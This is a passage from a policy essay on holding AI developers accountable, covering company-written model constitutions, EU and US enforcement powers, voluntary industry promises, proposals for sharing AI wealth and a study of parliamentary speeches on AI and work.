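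However, the company can change these rules whenever it likes, and they do not fully cover the models it trains for specialised uses. Training may also fail to make a model follow them. Outsiders who see Claude break the rules cannot force the company to act. A government that disliked the rules could buy a model without them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. About half of the ideas in the resulting document matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. It later added one of the public's principles, about respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial models, but the participants had no say in which principles it kept.

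Abiri would take that choice away from the company. Every developer whose most advanced models operated in the country, in government or private use, would have to train them on the constitution the public had drafted. He thinks this would fix two problems. People would know the principles behind a model's decisions and could debate them, even if they still could not follow its reasoning in a particular case. The principles would also come from a particular political community rather than from a company writing for the whole world.

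His plan includes courts for AI and a system for checking compliance. Without these, it would be a larger version of the 2023 experiment. He presents the plan as a thought experiment and assumes that training can make models follow a constitution, as developers claim. Even if it can, the plan would protect people only while the state enforcing the constitution was itself accountable. A dictator could hold a national consultation and still train every model in the country to serve him.

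### Who can punish a developer

The European Union has the strongest general powers over AI developers. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order changes and, if necessary, make a company withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic recently had, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

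The Commission appears not to have fined any developer under these powers, but it has had them for only a few months. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a ruler who wanted an automated army. Europeans have some control over the Commission, because the parliament they elect can dismiss it as a whole by a two-thirds vote.

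In the United States, most binding rules on AI come from the states. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, which gives the public information that does not depend on the companies' goodwill. An audit works as a sanction only if someone can act on a bad result, so it matters who chooses the auditor and who can punish the company. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the states may have to defend their right to enforce these rules.

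The White House accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The government cannot enforce these promises, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaking them. A regulator might argue that a company that broke its public promises had deceived its customers, but that would be an uncertain and indirect way to enforce them.

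Also in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who see the work every day could learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year. By Bovens's definition, though, they supply only the question-and-answer part of accountability, and the company can ask them to leave. They would be far more useful if the law guaranteed their access and let them report directly to a regulator who could stop a project.

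### Whether the companies should draft the settlement

AI companies have also published plans for sharing the wealth. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a robot tax. Anthropic has discussed wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for workers who lose their jobs. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that no such plan will last.

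Hall's first reason is that powerful people have rarely granted a lasting social settlement before others organised to demand one. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers occupied factories and rival politicians promised far more radical measures. Hall also thinks the public would distrust a bargain from the companies responsible for the disruption, and he compares their plans to one side's opening offer in a negotiation that the other side has not joined. Finally, he expects that once people start losing jobs, they will want much more, such as bans on AI in some industries or a requirement that workers consent to automation.

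The argument is persuasive about who should settle the terms, but less so as a reason to ignore the companies' ideas. A public wealth fund is no worse because OpenAI proposed it. German workers kept the pensions that Bismarck introduced to weaken the socialists. A better reason for caution is that the companies mainly offer income and would still control the technology.

Hall wrote in May 2026 that a real backlash had not begun, and guessed that it would come if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI. In recent American elections, the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could decide a close contest. The votes against data centres in November suggest that the backlash came sooner than he expected. Hall had discounted that kind of opposition because it might reflect a dislike of having large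 buildings nearby, which surely explains some of it.

Legislators are mostly thinking about other things. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work. The researchers used a language model to classify what the speakers wanted to do about it:

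| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Support adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people for losses | 2.3% |

Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly wanted to speed up AI adoption. Social democrats leaned the same way but worried more about jobs, and the radical left most clearly supported restrictions. Parties in government were more enthusiastic about AI than parties in opposition.

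The figures do not suggest that parliaments are preparing for a world without work, although they cover speeches rather than laws, and a party that says little about compensation may already support a generous welfare state. The figures are somewhat more encouraging about checks on power. Legislators mentioned regulation more than nine times as often as compensation, and that category includes giving workers a voice, limiting surveillance and banning some uses of AI.

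### Acting while people still have leverage

Hall opposes adopting radical policies before anyone knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment. He points out that experts in the 1960s were sure overpopulation would be the great problem of their time, and they were wrong. He wants companies and governments to measure job losses carefully now, and lawmakers to write laws that take effect only if the losses reach a set level. For example, a law might require AI companies to share their profits once unemployment passes 8%.

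Carvalho wants governments to act before the winners know who they are and organise to defend their gains. This raises the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson described, except that here the promise to share comes before the gains. A company gives up little by promising today to share profits that it may never earn. If the profits arrive, it will have more to lose by keeping the promise and more money to spend on escaping it, while the workers who might have enforced the promise will have lost their jobs. Hall's triggers handle uncertainty about the technology well, but they make the commitment problem worse if the legislature can repeal them just before they take effect.

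Alaska's experience suggests that a promise lasts longer in a constitution than in an ordinary statute. Voters wrote protection of the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal into the state constitution, and it is still in force fifty years later. The dividend formula was left to an ordinary statute, and a governor broke it the first time money was really short. Californians who oppose taxes on wealth seem to have understood this difference, since the legislature cannot overturn the ban in Proposition 42.

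Democracies probably still have time to do the same for the public. Most national income still goes to workers, governments still need their taxes, and the AI industry lost most of the competitive races it spent money on in 2026. Countries where people can't vote their rulers out and the police already use AI to watch them may have much less time left.

A constitution is better suited to protecting the public's power to dismiss whoever sets the rate of a token tax than to fixing the rate itself, which might be useless in ten years. It could also require elected control of any public fund, guarantee access for outside inspectors, and bar machines from using force against citizens without the agreement of many people who are free to refuse. The limit on machines is the most urgent, since a ruler with an obedient automated army could ignore the other protections.
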